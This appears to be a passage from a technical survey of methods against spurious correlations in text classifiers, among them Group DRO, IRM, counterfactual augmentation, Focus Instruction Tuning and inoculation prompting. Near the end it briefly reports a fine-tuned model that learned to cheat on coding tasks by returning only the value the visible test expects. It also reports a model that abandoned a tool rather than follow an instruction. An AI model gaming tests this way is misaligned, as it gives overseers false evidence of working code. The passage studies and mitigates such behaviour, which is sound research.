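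Reweighting makes training depend heavily on the few reviews that break the correlation. Statisticians often measure the resulting loss of information with an effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². For 1,000 weighted reviews, it is about 360 at a co-occurrence rate of 0.9 and only about 40 at 0.99. Feder and colleagues make the same point in theory. In their experiment on restaurant reviews, where mentioning food had correlated with the rating in training, reweighting raised accuracy only from 0.64 to 0.68.

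Balancing only the labels takes less work because nobody has to identify the spurious feature. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) cites evidence that this can also help the worst-performing groups.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) changes the objective and leaves the data alone. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, train a model to minimise its loss on whichever group it currently handles worst:

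minimise over θ: max over g of E[ℓ(θ; (x, y))], with (x, y) drawn from group g

θ stands for the model's weights, g for a group, and ℓ for the loss on text x with correct label y. The expectation is the average loss over the training texts in that group. Ordinary training would average over all the texts, so a small group would hardly count.

Suppose 90% of reviews follow the keyword pattern. One model gets 3% of these wrong and 43% of the exceptions wrong, while another gets 15% of both wrong. Ordinary training would prefer the first model, because its average error is 7%. Group DRO would prefer the second, because its worst error is 15% and not 43%. (This treats the error rate as the loss, which real training only approximates.)

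Sagawa and colleagues tested Group DRO on MNLI, dividing the examples into six groups by label and by whether they contained a negation word. When they trained BERT until it fitted the training data almost perfectly, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy only from 65.7% to 66.4% compared with ordinary training. The model already got about 99% of the training examples right in every group, so there was almost no loss to reweight. When they stopped training early, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7%, while average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.4%.

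Ye and colleagues call it a strong assumption that group labels are available during training, even though the model doesn't need them afterward. In toxic comment detection, for example, someone would have to mark every identity that each comment mentions.

### A first model's mistakes

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid labelling the training groups by using an ordinary model to find the exceptions. They train it briefly, collect the training examples it gets wrong (the error set, E), and then train a second model on

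λ_up × (sum of losses on E) + (sum of losses on all other examples)

The multiplier λ_up sets how much more the first model's mistakes count. If the shortcut is easy to learn, a briefly trained model should mostly fail on texts where the shortcut points to the wrong label. With longer training it might memorise these texts too, leaving the error set empty.

On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 57.4% to 69.3%, nearly matching Group DRO's 69.9%. But Liu and colleagues note that balancing the toxic and non-toxic labels did about as well as Group DRO there, so results on this dataset are weak evidence for the more elaborate methods.

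Just Train Twice helped less on MNLI, where it raised worst-group accuracy from 67.9% to 72.6%. This may be partly because the error set contained few examples that contradict the shortcut. The ordinary model did worst on neutral pairs with a negation word, but these made up 1.0% of the training data and only 2.2% of the error set, so most of the extra weight went to examples that were difficult for other reasons.

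The method also still needs some group labels. Liu and colleagues used a small labelled validation set to choose settings such as λ_up and the length of the first training run. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on the water-bird images fell from 86.7% to 62.5%. So a developer still has to know what the shortcut is, even if she labels far fewer examples.

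### Edited copies of the texts

Counterfactual augmentation adds versions of each training text in which the spurious feature has a different value but the label stays the same. With N texts and K feature values, the model minimises

(1 / NK) × Σ over texts i and values c of ℓ(h(x_i(c)), y_i)

Here x_i(c) is text i rewritten to have feature value c, h is the classifier and y_i is the original label. The augmented data form a balanced set because every label appears equally often with every feature value.

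The rewrites are hard to get right. Feder and colleagues describe a caregiver who mostly treats patients with high blood pressure and always records their readings. A language model asked to imitate this caregiver's notes might invent blood pressure readings for other patients, mistaking a fact about the patients for part of the caregiver's style. Feder and colleagues therefore use other recorded information, such as medications and lab results, to find comparable patients before creating the new version of a note.

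In one study, researchers matched restaurant reviews that had the same food and overall ratings but differed in whether they mentioned food. A language model then rewrote each review to be more or less detailed, using the matched reviews as a guide. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the results.

| Training data | Accuracy on original CEBaB | Accuracy on the spurious version |
|---|---|---|
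| Unchanged | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Reweighted | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Extra reviews without matching | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Matched rewrites guided by the causal structure | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The matched rewrites raised accuracy on the spurious version by 11 points and lowered it on the original by only one. Adding reviews without matching lowered both scores, probably in part because new reviews can repeat the correlation in the old ones. In a separate simulation, Feder and colleagues deliberately made the counterfactuals inaccurate and found that reweighting became the better choice only when the inaccuracy was severe. But the simulated data were lists of numbers, for which the correct counterfactual is known, and nobody has a comparable way to check a rewritten review.

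### Several training environments

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). IRM requires training data divided into environments, such as reviews from different websites, in which the shortcut's link to the label varies while the core feature's link stays the same. It does not require shortcut labels or edited texts. It aims to find a representation of the input for which the same classifier is the best possible in every environment.

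That problem is too hard to solve directly, so most experiments use an approximation called IRMv1:

minimise over Φ: Σ over environments e of [ R^e(Φ) + λ × ‖∇_w R^e(w · Φ)‖² at w = 1 ]

Φ is the model, which turns a text into a score for each label, and R^e(Φ) is its average loss in environment e. The number w multiplies all the scores and stays fixed at 1 during training. The gradient ∇_w measures whether making the scores slightly larger or smaller would reduce the loss in that environment. If it would, the model's predictions there are underconfident or overconfident. Squaring the gradient penalises both errors, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

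Suppose a planted token agrees with the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in another. A model that uses only the token does best on the combined data by predicting the indicated label with 80% confidence, which is too high for the first environment and too low for the second. Its score for that label is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, so the gradients are 1.39 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 0.139 and 1.39 × (0.8 − 0.9) = −0.139. Squaring the gradients, adding them and multiplying by λ = 100 gives a total penalty of 3.84.

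Suppose another model uses a core feature that agrees with the label 80% of the time in both environments. Each model's losses add up to 1.00 over the two environments, so ordinary training does not favor either one, and using both features would lower the loss further. Under IRMv1, the core-feature model has a total of 1.00 and the token model 4.84. Random guessing, with a total of 1.39, is better than relying on the token this much.

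### IRM on three kinds of planted shortcut

Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRM on the three tasks and three causes described earlier. They used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT with about 66 million parameters, to turn each text into 768 numbers. They left DistilBERT unchanged and trained only a linear layer that weights these numbers to produce the answer. Ordinary training and IRM therefore adjusted the same weights and differed only in their objective.

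The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs with λ = 100. The shortcut correlates with the label in the held-out data as it does in training, and the reversed test flips this correlation.

| Cause of the shortcut | Task | Held-out: ordinary → IRM | Reversed: ordinary → IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label produces it | Book reviews | 81.4 → 75.8 | 11.7 → 67.2 |
| | News | 81.0 → 76.9 | 41.7 → 79.8 |
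| | Film plots | 81.2 → 79.0 | 14.7 → 72.8 |
| Confounding | Book reviews | 86.9 → 83.3 | 50.1 → 63.8 |
| | News | 86.2 → 74.5 | 24.4 → 69.9 |
| | Film plots | 74.0 → 71.8 | 62.2 → 69.1 |
| Selection | Book reviews | 84.3 → 78.8 | 54.4 → 72.1 |
| | News | 92.6 → 88.1 | 75.6 → 83.6 |
| | Film plots | 79.4 → 71.6 | 20.9 → 70.1 |

IRM did better on all nine reversed tests, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, and worse on all nine held-out sets, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. Some loss on held-out data is unavoidable because the shortcut helps there.

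IRM reduced reliance on the shortcut but did not always remove it. On book reviews with confounding, the IRM model scored 83.3% on held-out data and 63.8% on the reversed test. A model that ignored the token should have scored about the same on both, or higher on the reversed test, which uses clean labels, so the token must still have influenced the IRM model's predictions despite the penalty.

Grunenwald and colleagues also varied how much the two environments differed. When the shortcut was equally strong in both, IRM had nothing to detect and did no better than ordinary training. Small differences were often enough to help, and larger ones tended to help more. (For confounding, the range they give can't be quite right. A gap of 0.18 centred on a probability of 0.05 would require a negative probability.)

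### How much of the gain comes from label noise

Grunenwald and colleagues added label noise in much of this work, and their results at different noise levels help show how much it matters. Each cell below gives the percent accuracy on the reversed test, first for ordinary training and then for IRM with λ = 100.

| Cause and task | No noise | 10% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label produces it: book reviews | 41.2 / 67.6 | 24.8 / 67.1 | 11.2 / 67.2 | 6.1 / 67.2 |
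| Label produces it: news | 80.7 / 73.3 | 64.5 / 78.2 | 41.0 / 80.2 | 30.9 / 80.5 |
| Label produces it: film plots | 51.6 / 68.5 | 35.0 / 71.6 | 14.9 / 73.3 | 7.5 / 73.8 |
| Confounding: book reviews | 78.4 / 73.7 | 77.7 / 73.0 | 75.2 / 72.3 | 73.8 / 71.0 |
| Confounding: news | 87.5 / 82.9 | 85.1 / 79.7 | 81.4 / 77.0 | 78.4 / 76.1 |
| Confounding: film plots | 81.3 / 77.9 | 80.7 / 77.6 | 79.6 / 75.5 | 78.6 / 74.8 |
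| Selection: book reviews | 55.5 / 71.1 | 45.1 / 67.9 | 30.2 / 70.5 | 27.3 / 67.3 |
| Selection: news | 75.4 / 83.1 | 55.4 / 81.5 | 42.2 / 79.7 | 36.6 / 77.9 |
| Selection: film plots | 54.2 / 70.7 | 38.4 / 70.4 | 20.0 / 67.7 | 12.6 / 68.5 |

When the label produces the shortcut, IRM's average advantage over ordinary training grows from 12 points without label noise to 51 points with 20% noise. When selection produces the shortcut, the advantage grows from 13 to 42 points. Most of this growth comes from ordinary training getting worse, since IRM's own accuracy changes fairly little. These results support the claim that IRM can keep using a weak core feature when a stronger but less stable shortcut is available. But the largest gains are on data with many wrong labels, and on news data with clean labels and a label-produced shortcut, IRM was 7.4 points worse than ordinary training.

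The confounding rows are harder to explain. Ordinary training beats IRM in all twelve cells, and it also beats the other three penalty settings that Grunenwald and colleagues tried. Yet they write that every version of IRM consistently outperformed ordinary training. Their main results also contradict these rows. Ordinary training scored 24.4% on news with confounding in the main results, but never below 78.4% in the noise experiment. The two experiments can't have used the same set-up, so the evidence that IRM works against confounding is much less secure than for the other two causes.

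The choice of λ probably also makes IRM look a little better than it would in practice. Grunenwald and colleagues picked 100 after comparing four values by their accuracy on reversed tests. A developer who doesn't know how the shortcut will change has no such test to tune on. The effect is probably modest where the four values gave similar results, but on news with a label-produced shortcut and no noise, their accuracy ranged from 67.7% to 80.9%.

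### Gender and actors' names

Planted tokens such as "moon" have no connection with book reviews, so Grunenwald and colleagues also tried cues whose meaning a pretrained model has already learned. On ten pairs of professions from Bias in Bios, IRM raised mean accuracy on the reversed test from 43.35% with ordinary training to 78.78%, and accuracy improved for every pair.

Models trained the ordinary way relied on gender more when the two professions were similar, probably because the words in a biography separate an attorney from a paralegal less easily than a rapper from a nurse. IRM raised average accuracy from 28.3% to 72.3% for the five most similar pairs and from 58.4% to 85.3% for the five least similar.

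Results for some pairs were weaker than the averages suggest. For attorneys and paralegals, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still slightly worse than guessing. For DJs and paralegals, the gain was 6.6 points with a standard deviation of 13.2 over three runs, so it could easily be due to chance. Similarity between occupations also doesn't fully explain the differences in accuracy. Accuracy with ordinary training was 47.1% for DJs and nurses, a dissimilar pair, and 41.9% for chiropractors and nurses, a similar one.

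These experiments again used flipped training labels, and a penalty ten times as large as before (λ = 1,000). In an additional test with six professions, run only once, a model trained the ordinary way still scored 70.6% after the reversal, and only about a quarter of its answers followed the misleading gender cue. IRM may have much less of a shortcut to remove when the text contains enough evidence about the profession.

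IRM had a clearer downside on ActorCorr, the film reviews with actors' names inserted. The "fall" columns show how many percentage points accuracy drops when the misleading name appears, and ACAC is their average.

| Training | Accuracy on all versions (%) | Fall: negative reviews with Freeman | Fall: positive reviews with Sandler | ACAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9 | 22.1 | 15.1 | 18.6 |
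| IRM, λ = 10 | 74.5 | 17.9 | 11.4 | 14.6 |
| IRM, λ = 50 | 73.2 | 13.4 | 3.1 | 8.2 |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 70.4 | 14.8 | −5.1 | 4.9 |

At λ = 10, reliance on the names fell by about a fifth and accuracy hardly changed. At λ = 100, accuracy fell by 3.5 points. ACAC was so low there partly because the two effects cancel. The absolute effect of the names and the loss of accuracy were both smaller at λ = 50 than at λ = 100.

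Whether the strongest penalty is worthwhile depends on how common misleading names are. Compared with ordinary training, it raised accuracy from 57.4% to 67.1% on reviews with a misleading name and lowered it from 75.9% to 71.6% on unedited reviews. In a collection of only these two kinds of review, the penalty would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 31% had a misleading name. Only 5% of the training reviews had any inserted name. A developer might still accept the loss if the cue were gender or race, because the errors would then affect particular people.

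The best value of λ also depended on how often the names appeared. When 25% of training reviews contained one of the names, λ = 50 cut ACAC from 29.1 to 11.5 points and raised accuracy from 71.7% to 72.8%. When 10% did, accuracy was highest at λ = 10.

### When nobody builds the environments

Earlier studies were less favourable to IRM. According to Grunenwald and colleagues, IRM showed no consistent advantage over ordinary training on the naturally occurring shifts in the WILDS benchmark, including shifts in text. Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) studied natural language inference in *IRM—when It Works and When It Doesn't* and reported serious obstacles to using IRM in realistic conditions. They moved in steps from artificial data with an artificial bias to natural data with a natural one. IRM brought little benefit when they treated MNLI's genres as environments, but it did better when they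 built environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

These findings are compatible with the newer ones. Grunenwald and colleagues varied the shortcut between environments and changed little else, whereas natural sources may not differ in the shortcut. MNLI's crowd workers, for example, may have used negation the same way for government texts as for fiction. If so, the cue would look as stable as the core feature.

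Differences in class proportions between natural sources can also make the core feature look unstable. Suppose a word appears in 80% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones on two websites. If 70% of the first site's reviews are positive, a review containing the word is positive about 90% of the time. If only 30% of the second site's reviews are positive, the figure is 63%. IRM would then penalise a good sign of sentiment almost as if it were a planted token. Grunenwald and colleagues kept the classes balanced, and they warn that their results therefore don't show that IRM would work when class proportions change.

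Some evidence from less artificial data favours IRM. Feder and colleagues trained models to find medical conditions in hospital notes and tested them on notes from other hospitals. IRM, Group DRO and reweighting all improved on ordinary training, but counterfactual augmentation did substantially better, raising precision by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8.

It is also unclear how far the results from a frozen DistilBERT apply to fully fine-tuned models. A large model can fit its training data so closely that the loss in every environment is nearly zero. The gradient in the IRM penalty is then nearly zero too, whether or not the model uses the shortcut. Group DRO had a similar problem when BERT fitted MNLI perfectly, which left almost no training loss to reweight. Grunenwald and colleagues raise this possibility for IRM and leave full fine-tuning to future work.

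They also didn't compare IRM with Group DRO or Just Train Twice. The comparison matters because anyone who can build environments around a known shortcut can usually also label the groups, and could simply rebalance the data. IRM would be most useful when a developer has several sources of data and doesn't know which shortcuts they contain, but the evidence for it is weakest in that case.

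## Training a model to obey an instruction to ignore a feature

The methods in the last section all determine during training which features a model will use, so a user who later wants a different choice has to train another model. Focus Instruction Tuning (FIT), for which Lamb and colleagues built Spurious Sentiment and SMNLI, lets the user make that choice in the prompt. It trains a model on instructions to focus on one feature or ignore another, so the same model can give different answers to the same text depending on the instruction.

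### How the training works

Each training example has a task instruction I (for instance, to say whether a review is positive or negative), a text x, a focus instruction I_focus and a target answer, which Lamb and colleagues call the focus label, y_focus. The focus instruction can be empty, name a feature to focus on, name a feature to ignore, or do both. The focus label is the correct label y if the focus instruction is empty, or if it is to focus on the core feature or ignore the spurious one. If the instruction is to focus on the spurious feature, the focus label is y_s, the label associated with that feature's value.

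A made-up review from Spurious Sentiment reads, "The plot crawls along with Bayesian patience and then simply stops." The sentiment is negative, but "Bayesian" is the keyword associated with positive reviews.

| Focus instruction | Focus label |
|---|---|
| None | Negative |
| Focus on the sentiment | Negative |
| Ignore the keyword | Negative |
| Focus on the sentiment and ignore the keyword | Negative |
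| Focus on the keyword | Positive |
| Focus on the keyword and ignore the sentiment | Positive |

If the review had praised the film, the answer in every row would be "positive", and the model could get all six right without reading the focus instruction. The model learns to switch only from reviews in which the keyword and the sentiment disagree. Half the reviews in the balanced training data are of this kind, but at a co-occurrence rate of 0.9 only a tenth would be.

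The objective is the usual one for fine-tuning a language model, with the focus label in place of the correct label:

minimise over θ: E[ −log p_θ(y_focus | I, I_focus, x) ]

Here p_θ is the probability that the model with weights θ assigns to the target answer. Suppose the model assigns "negative" a probability of 90% for the review above, regardless of the focus instruction. Its loss is then 0.11 when the instruction is to ignore the keyword and 2.30 when the instruction is to focus on it. Both losses can be small only if the model's answer depends on the instruction.

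In 5% of the training examples, the focus instruction is empty. These examples teach the model to handle prompts that just ask for the sentiment. Without them, the tuning data would contain no such prompts, and nothing would discourage the model from answering them with the keyword's label. Most users would write prompts of this kind, but they make up only a small share of the training data, so it is important to test the model without a focus instruction.

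Lamb and colleagues score the models by focus accuracy, the share of N test texts on which the model's answer ŷ equals the focus label:

A(I_focus) = (1/N) × (number of texts with ŷ = y_focus)

Under an instruction to focus on the keyword, a high focus accuracy therefore means that the model gets many sentiments wrong, on purpose.

One of these scores alone doesn't show that a model obeys. A model that always gives the true sentiment, whatever the instruction, would score 100% under "ignore the keyword". It would score ρ under "focus on the keyword", where ρ is the share of reviews in which the keyword points to the true sentiment. That share is 50% on balanced data and 90% on the test set with the higher rate. A model that always follows the keyword would score ρ under "ignore the keyword" and 100% under "focus on the keyword". Only a model that changes which feature it uses according to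 the instruction can do well under both instructions at every value of ρ.

### Switching between features and resisting a shortcut

Lamb and colleagues tuned three open models of modest size, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B, and repeated each experiment four times. One comparison model was fine-tuned on the true labels without any focus instructions. Llama's focus accuracies on Spurious Sentiment were as follows.

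| Training | Told to ignore the keyword | Told to focus on the keyword |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning on true labels | 0.952 | 0.445 |
| Focus Instruction Tuning | 0.950 | 0.998 |

FIT made no difference when the instruction was to ignore the keyword. It helped only when the instruction was to use the keyword. There, the plainly tuned model scored close to 50%, as expected from a model that keeps giving the true sentiment.

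This follows from the balanced training set, which gives a model no reason to use the keyword during plain fine-tuning. A model that doesn't use the keyword can follow an instruction to ignore it without changing its behavior. The 5% error rate in both rows probably comes mostly from reviews whose sentiment is hard to read.

The experiment shows that a model can learn to switch between two features on request, and do it almost perfectly when one of them is a single conspicuous word. It is much weaker evidence that an instruction can stop a model from using a shortcut it has already learned. To test that, researchers would need to fine-tune a model on reviews in which the keyword agrees with the sentiment 90% of the time, check that it fails on the flipped test set, and measure how much of the failure an instruction to ignore the keyword removes. Someone who already has balanced data and only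 wants the sentiment can use ordinary fine-tuning.

FIT also teaches the model a shortcut that balanced data would not. A model has no reason to connect "Bayesian" with positive reviews until FIT rewards it for doing so on examples whose instructions tell it to use the keyword. After tuning, the model has learned the link, and the prompt determines whether it uses it. The examples with empty instructions therefore have to train the model to ignore the link by default.

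The ability to switch is useful in itself when different users need different features from the same text. With the earlier pictures of land birds and water birds, for example, no fixed choice of feature would work for a model that has to answer questions about both the bird and the habitat.

SMNLI is a harder test of the same ability because genre is spread across a whole text rather than marked by a single word. On the three genres from training (government, fiction and travel), the tuned models could answer by either inference or genre. On three new genres, such as texts from the magazine *Verbatim*, they could still judge the inference when told to use it or to ignore genre. They did badly when told to answer by genre, because they had never learned the labels for the new genres.

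A model tuned in the ordinary way would not have learned to link a new genre such as *Verbatim* to any label either, so success on new genres does not require the model to suppress a learned shortcut. The result does show that tuning on three genres did not damage the model's ability to judge inferences in others.

### What BBQ adds

Lamb and colleagues trained on six attributes of BBQ, the set of questions about stereotypes, and held out three others for testing. They did not rebalance the dataset. Suppose the text of the scene after the maths class makes clear that the boy is struggling, and the question is who is bad at maths. A model that obeys should answer "the boy" when told to ignore gender and "the girl" when told to focus on it. If the text gives no information about either child, the answers should be "unknown" and "the girl", respectively.

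Following stereotypes doesn't help a model answer BBQ's questions correctly. But unlike with Spurious Sentiment, the model was already exposed to many of the stereotypes in pretraining, so it has a tendency to use them that an instruction could suppress.

That makes BBQ the closest of the three tests to real bias, but plain fine-tuning can again explain a good score under "ignore". A model trained on BBQ's correct answers can learn to name a person only when the text settles the question. It would then do the same for religion or disability, even if it had learned nothing about ignoring an attribute. To show that the instruction itself has an effect, one has to compare the same tuned model with and without it, or compare FIT with plain fine-tuning on the held-out attributes.

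The opposite instruction, to focus on a held-out attribute, is more revealing. The model must then give the stereotyped answer about a kind of group for which it saw no stereotyped answers in training. Lamb and colleagues report that steering generalises to unseen features. This is consistent with the failure on unseen genres, because the two tests require different knowledge. The label for *Verbatim* is arbitrary, so a model can't guess it. The pretrained model already contains the stereotypes about a held-out group, so it only needs to have learned what an instruction to focus on an attribute means. The result is also a positive control, because it shows that when the model was told to ignore the attribute, it could have used the stereotype but didn't.

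### How far a bare instruction gets

All of this takes training, but most people who want a model to ignore something just tell it to. Lamb and colleagues therefore included two baselines without tuning. In the zero-shot baseline, the model receives the focus instruction and the text, and the few-shot baseline adds some solved examples to the prompt. Neither matched the tuned models across the range of focus instructions, but the reasons differ by instruction.

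A zero-shot model has no information that "Bayesian" stands for "positive". Even a model that follows instructions well would have to guess if told to answer by the keyword, so a low zero-shot score reflects missing information. Solved examples can supply the link if the model infers it from a few cases.

The instruction to ignore the keyword requires no such information, and its effect is best measured by comparing the same untuned model's scores with and without it. Even that comparison can't show much on Spurious Sentiment, because an untuned model has no particular reason to treat "Bayesian" as praise. Its errors come mainly from misreading the sentiment, and an instruction about the keyword can't fix those. A fair test of the instruction alone needs a feature that already affects the model's answers.

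Si and colleagues prompted models with solved examples in which two features predicted the label equally well, then added an instruction favouring one of them. According to *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), the instructions could change which feature a model used, but strong preferences from pretraining were difficult to override.

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) measured whether models ignore a person's race and gender. They wrote 65 scenarios in which someone must decide yes or no about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each scenario had eight versions that differed only in the person's race and gender (with matching pronouns), and a ninth that mentioned neither. The ninth shows how the model answers when it doesn't know the person's race or gender, so a model that ignores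 them should answer the other eight the same way.

They measured each answer in logits, the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". The table gives the average distance between a model's answers with and without the demographic information.

| Added to the prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
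| Answer as if you didn't know race and gender | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Judge only a rewritten version without them | 3.81 | 7.25 |

A distance of 1.34 logits would move a 50% chance of "yes" to 79% or 21%, depending on the direction. Every instruction increased the distance. The instruction that most literally described what the researchers wanted, the answer the model would have given in ignorance, increased it most.

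In the last row, the model first received the full scenario, then a redacted version presented as if the model had written it, and then a request to judge only the redacted text. Its answers were still far from those of a model given only the redacted text.

Christian and Mazor also checked whether the answers favoured some groups over others. The first three instructions partly reduced this bias, but both models still favoured Black people under all three. Qwen's preference for women persisted under two of them and grew slightly. After the redaction, neither race nor gender helped to predict either model's answers.

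The two measures can disagree because an instruction may push the answers for all groups in the same direction. If a model becomes more likely to say "yes" to everyone, it treats the groups more alike, but nobody gets the decision that a model unaware of their race and gender would have made. Both models said "yes" more often when told to ignore race and gender. Averages over scenarios can also hide overcorrection. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 at first favoured men by 0.67 logits, consistently across races. When asked to answer as if it didn't know race or gender, it favoured women by 1.95 logits.

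The larger distances may overstate the damage somewhat. The blind version had no added instruction, and almost any extra sentence in a prompt can shift a model's probabilities. Adding the same instruction to the blind version would show how much of the shift is related to race and gender. A large distance in logits also doesn't necessarily change the decision, since a model that moves from 98% to 99.9% "yes" still answers "yes".

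Christian and Mazor then let the models send a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. If the prompt leaves out race and gender, the copy can't use them, whatever its biases. But when told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 called the copy in only 24% of cases and Qwen in 30%. Even then, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in a third of these calls and Qwen in 78%. Deletion works well in these scenarios because the researchers control every word. But in the Bias in Bios biographies, classifiers could still predict gender well above chance after names and pronouns were removed.

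Other studies from 2026 also find that such instructions are unreliable, though they differ in how much they can prove:

- *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) told two models not to penalise grammar, spelling or informal language when grading. Both still marked down the writing style, with effects from medium to very large. The finding shows that the instruction didn't remove the bias. Whether it reduced the bias at all would take a comparison with a prompt that leaves it out.
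- *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) told models to ignore details of a situation that have no moral relevance. This gave no consistent benefit, and in small Gemma and Llama models the details had more effect than before.
- In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), the wording of a tool's description changed how unpleasant models said a task was. An instruction to treat that wording as cosmetic left the effect in place in two of four models, Gemini and Grok. Opus stopped using the tool altogether, which avoids the problem without solving it.

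The first two papers conclude that the biases are too deeply embedded in a model for prompts to correct. That may be right, but a failed prompt is weak evidence for it. A model might be able to ignore the feature but not connect the prompt's wording with that ability. FIT is meant to teach that connection through training.

An instruction can also work too broadly. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* found that debiasing prompts raised accuracy on BBQ in ambiguous contexts but sharply lowered it where the text gives the answer. With Llama 3.1, a prompting method called Self-Debiasing reached 87.7% in ambiguous contexts but only 73.0% in the others. The obvious explanation is that the model became more likely to answer "unknown" in general. It then avoids the stereotype about girls and maths, but also fails to say that the girl is struggling when the text says so. This would look like a success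 on a test with only ambiguous questions.

### What Focus Instruction Tuning requires

The clearest limit of FIT is that someone has to name the spurious feature and give each training text a value for it and a label that goes with that value. Planted keywords and BBQ's annotations provide both, but ordinary data do not. Automated searches, like the one that found "sitcom" and "recycled" in SST-2, can suggest candidate features. Lamb and colleagues' results on BBQ's held-out attributes also partly address the problem, since a model that generalises doesn't need labels for every feature. But those attributes come from the same dataset and have the same question format as the six in training, so the results are poor evidence about shortcuts of a quite different kind. A user also still has to suspect a feature before telling the model to ignore it.

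Lamb and colleagues also had difficulty with HANS, because its features overlap. Two of its three rules are narrower versions of the third, the word-overlap rule, and all three predict entailment. It is unclear what a model should answer when told to use one of the narrower rules and ignore the word-overlap rule, or the reverse, so some of the difficulty comes from the instruction rather than the model. Features of real texts overlap in a similar way. For example, the name of a surgical specialty is evidence about both the surgeon's gender and the job.

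All three main tests also have a short list of possible answers, which makes a focus label possible. A request to summarize a job application while ignoring the applicant's age has no single right answer to train on and no obvious y_s.

A 2026 follow-up raises a further objection, that focus accuracy measures only outputs. Chung, Han and colleagues (2026), in *FiLoRA*, tried to control which parts of a model contribute to an answer. They worked with models that handle images or sound as well as text. One task is to recognise a film's genre, where the plot is the core feature and the colours and typography of the poster are spurious. They freeze the original model and train several small sets of additional weights, one for each type of evidence:

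W' = W + Σ over groups g of g_g(I) × ΔW_g

W is a weight matrix of the frozen model, ΔW_g is the addition for group g, and the gate g_g(I) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the instruction I. An instruction to ignore the poster should lower the gate for visual appearance. As in FIT, the training target is the true label for some instructions and the shortcut's label for others.

To measure reliance, they calculated how strongly the probability of the target answer responds to a small change in each gate.

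| Instruction | Sensitivity to core gates | Sensitivity to spurious gates |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on the core feature | 0.184 | 0.071 |
| Neutral | 0.112 | 0.098 |
| Ignore the core feature | 0.069 | 0.153 |

The pattern is the intended one, but the measure depends on each gate controlling only the feature it is named for. If the weights in the "appearance" group also carry some information about the plot, turning them down removes more than appearance. The frozen model can also keep using the poster through W, which has no gate. In a test that doesn't depend on the gates, Chung and colleagues removed the spurious features and counted how often predictions changed. FiLoRA's predictions changed less often than those from ordinary fine-tuning or prompting alone. However, Chung and colleagues grade every answer against the true label, so their results don't show whether FiLoRA obeys an instruction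 to use the spurious feature as well as FIT does.

FIT also makes a model better at giving biased answers on request. To teach it what focusing on gender means, Lamb and colleagues train it to say that the girl is bad at maths, and the held-out results suggest that it can then give stereotyped answers about groups that were not in the training data. These examples are useful because a model trained only on the correct answers could ignore the focus instructions. The added bias is a small problem in a research model, but in a product, anyone who can write the prompt could ask for the stereotype. A developer who never wants stereotyped answers therefore has little reason to train a model to give them on request.

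## Asking for the shortcut during training so that it is not learned

Focus Instruction Tuning trains a model to use a shortcut when the prompt asks for it. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, also ask for the shortcut during training, but only so that the model won't use it later. They take training answers that show some unwanted behaviour, leave them unchanged, and add to every training prompt an instruction that requests the behaviour. At test time they drop the instruction, hoping the model has learned to show the behaviour only on request.

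In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on programming solutions that return the value the visible test case expects. With ordinary training prompts, the model learned to cheat this way. When the training prompts asked for code that works only on that test case, the model cheated less at test time and wrote correct solutions more often. Anthropic has since used the technique when training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to company risk reports that *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites.

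### The ambiance experiment

To test the method on a spurious correlation, Wichers and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small chat model, to score CEBaB restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. They kept only training reviews that either mention ambiance and have a score of 3 or 4, or don't mention it and have a score of 0, 1 or 2. The test reviews reverse this pattern.

Each prompt also lists the topics the review mentions, such as "food, service". Wichers and colleagues added these tags to make the shortcut easier to learn. The model can look for one word in a list instead of having to recognise a remark about the lighting or the music.

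A model could use ambiance to choose the upper or lower part of the scale, and sentiment to choose the exact score within that part. It could then get every training review right and every test review wrong. A model that uses only sentiment could also get every training review right, because the labels are genuine. The training data therefore don't determine which of the two models a developer gets, a situation D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification.

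The experiment tests whether a model can resist a shortcut while learning the task. This is much harder than a test with balanced training data because every training example supports the shortcut. Most methods that change the training data or objective would not help here. Reweighting and Group DRO need some reviews that break the pattern, and IRM needs a second source of data in which the pattern is weaker. With inoculation, a person supplies the missing information in a written sentence.

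Wichers and colleagues tried six such sentences about ambiance, plus controls about an unrelated topic.

| Sentence in the training prompt | Type |
|---|---|
| "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews" | Describes the pattern (best of the six) |
| The same, for reviews "with ambiance in the Review categories" | Describes the pattern |
| The same, for reviews "about ambiance" | Describes the pattern without mentioning the tags |
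| Ambiance reviews score 3 or 4, and others 0, 1 or 2 | Describes the pattern with exact scores |
| "Give reviews with the ambiance category a higher sentiment than other reviews" | Tells the model what to do (worst of the six) |
| The same, for reviews "with review category ambiance" | Tells the model what to do |
| Reviews in the food category have higher sentiment | Control |
| Reviews in the shoe size category have higher sentiment | Control |

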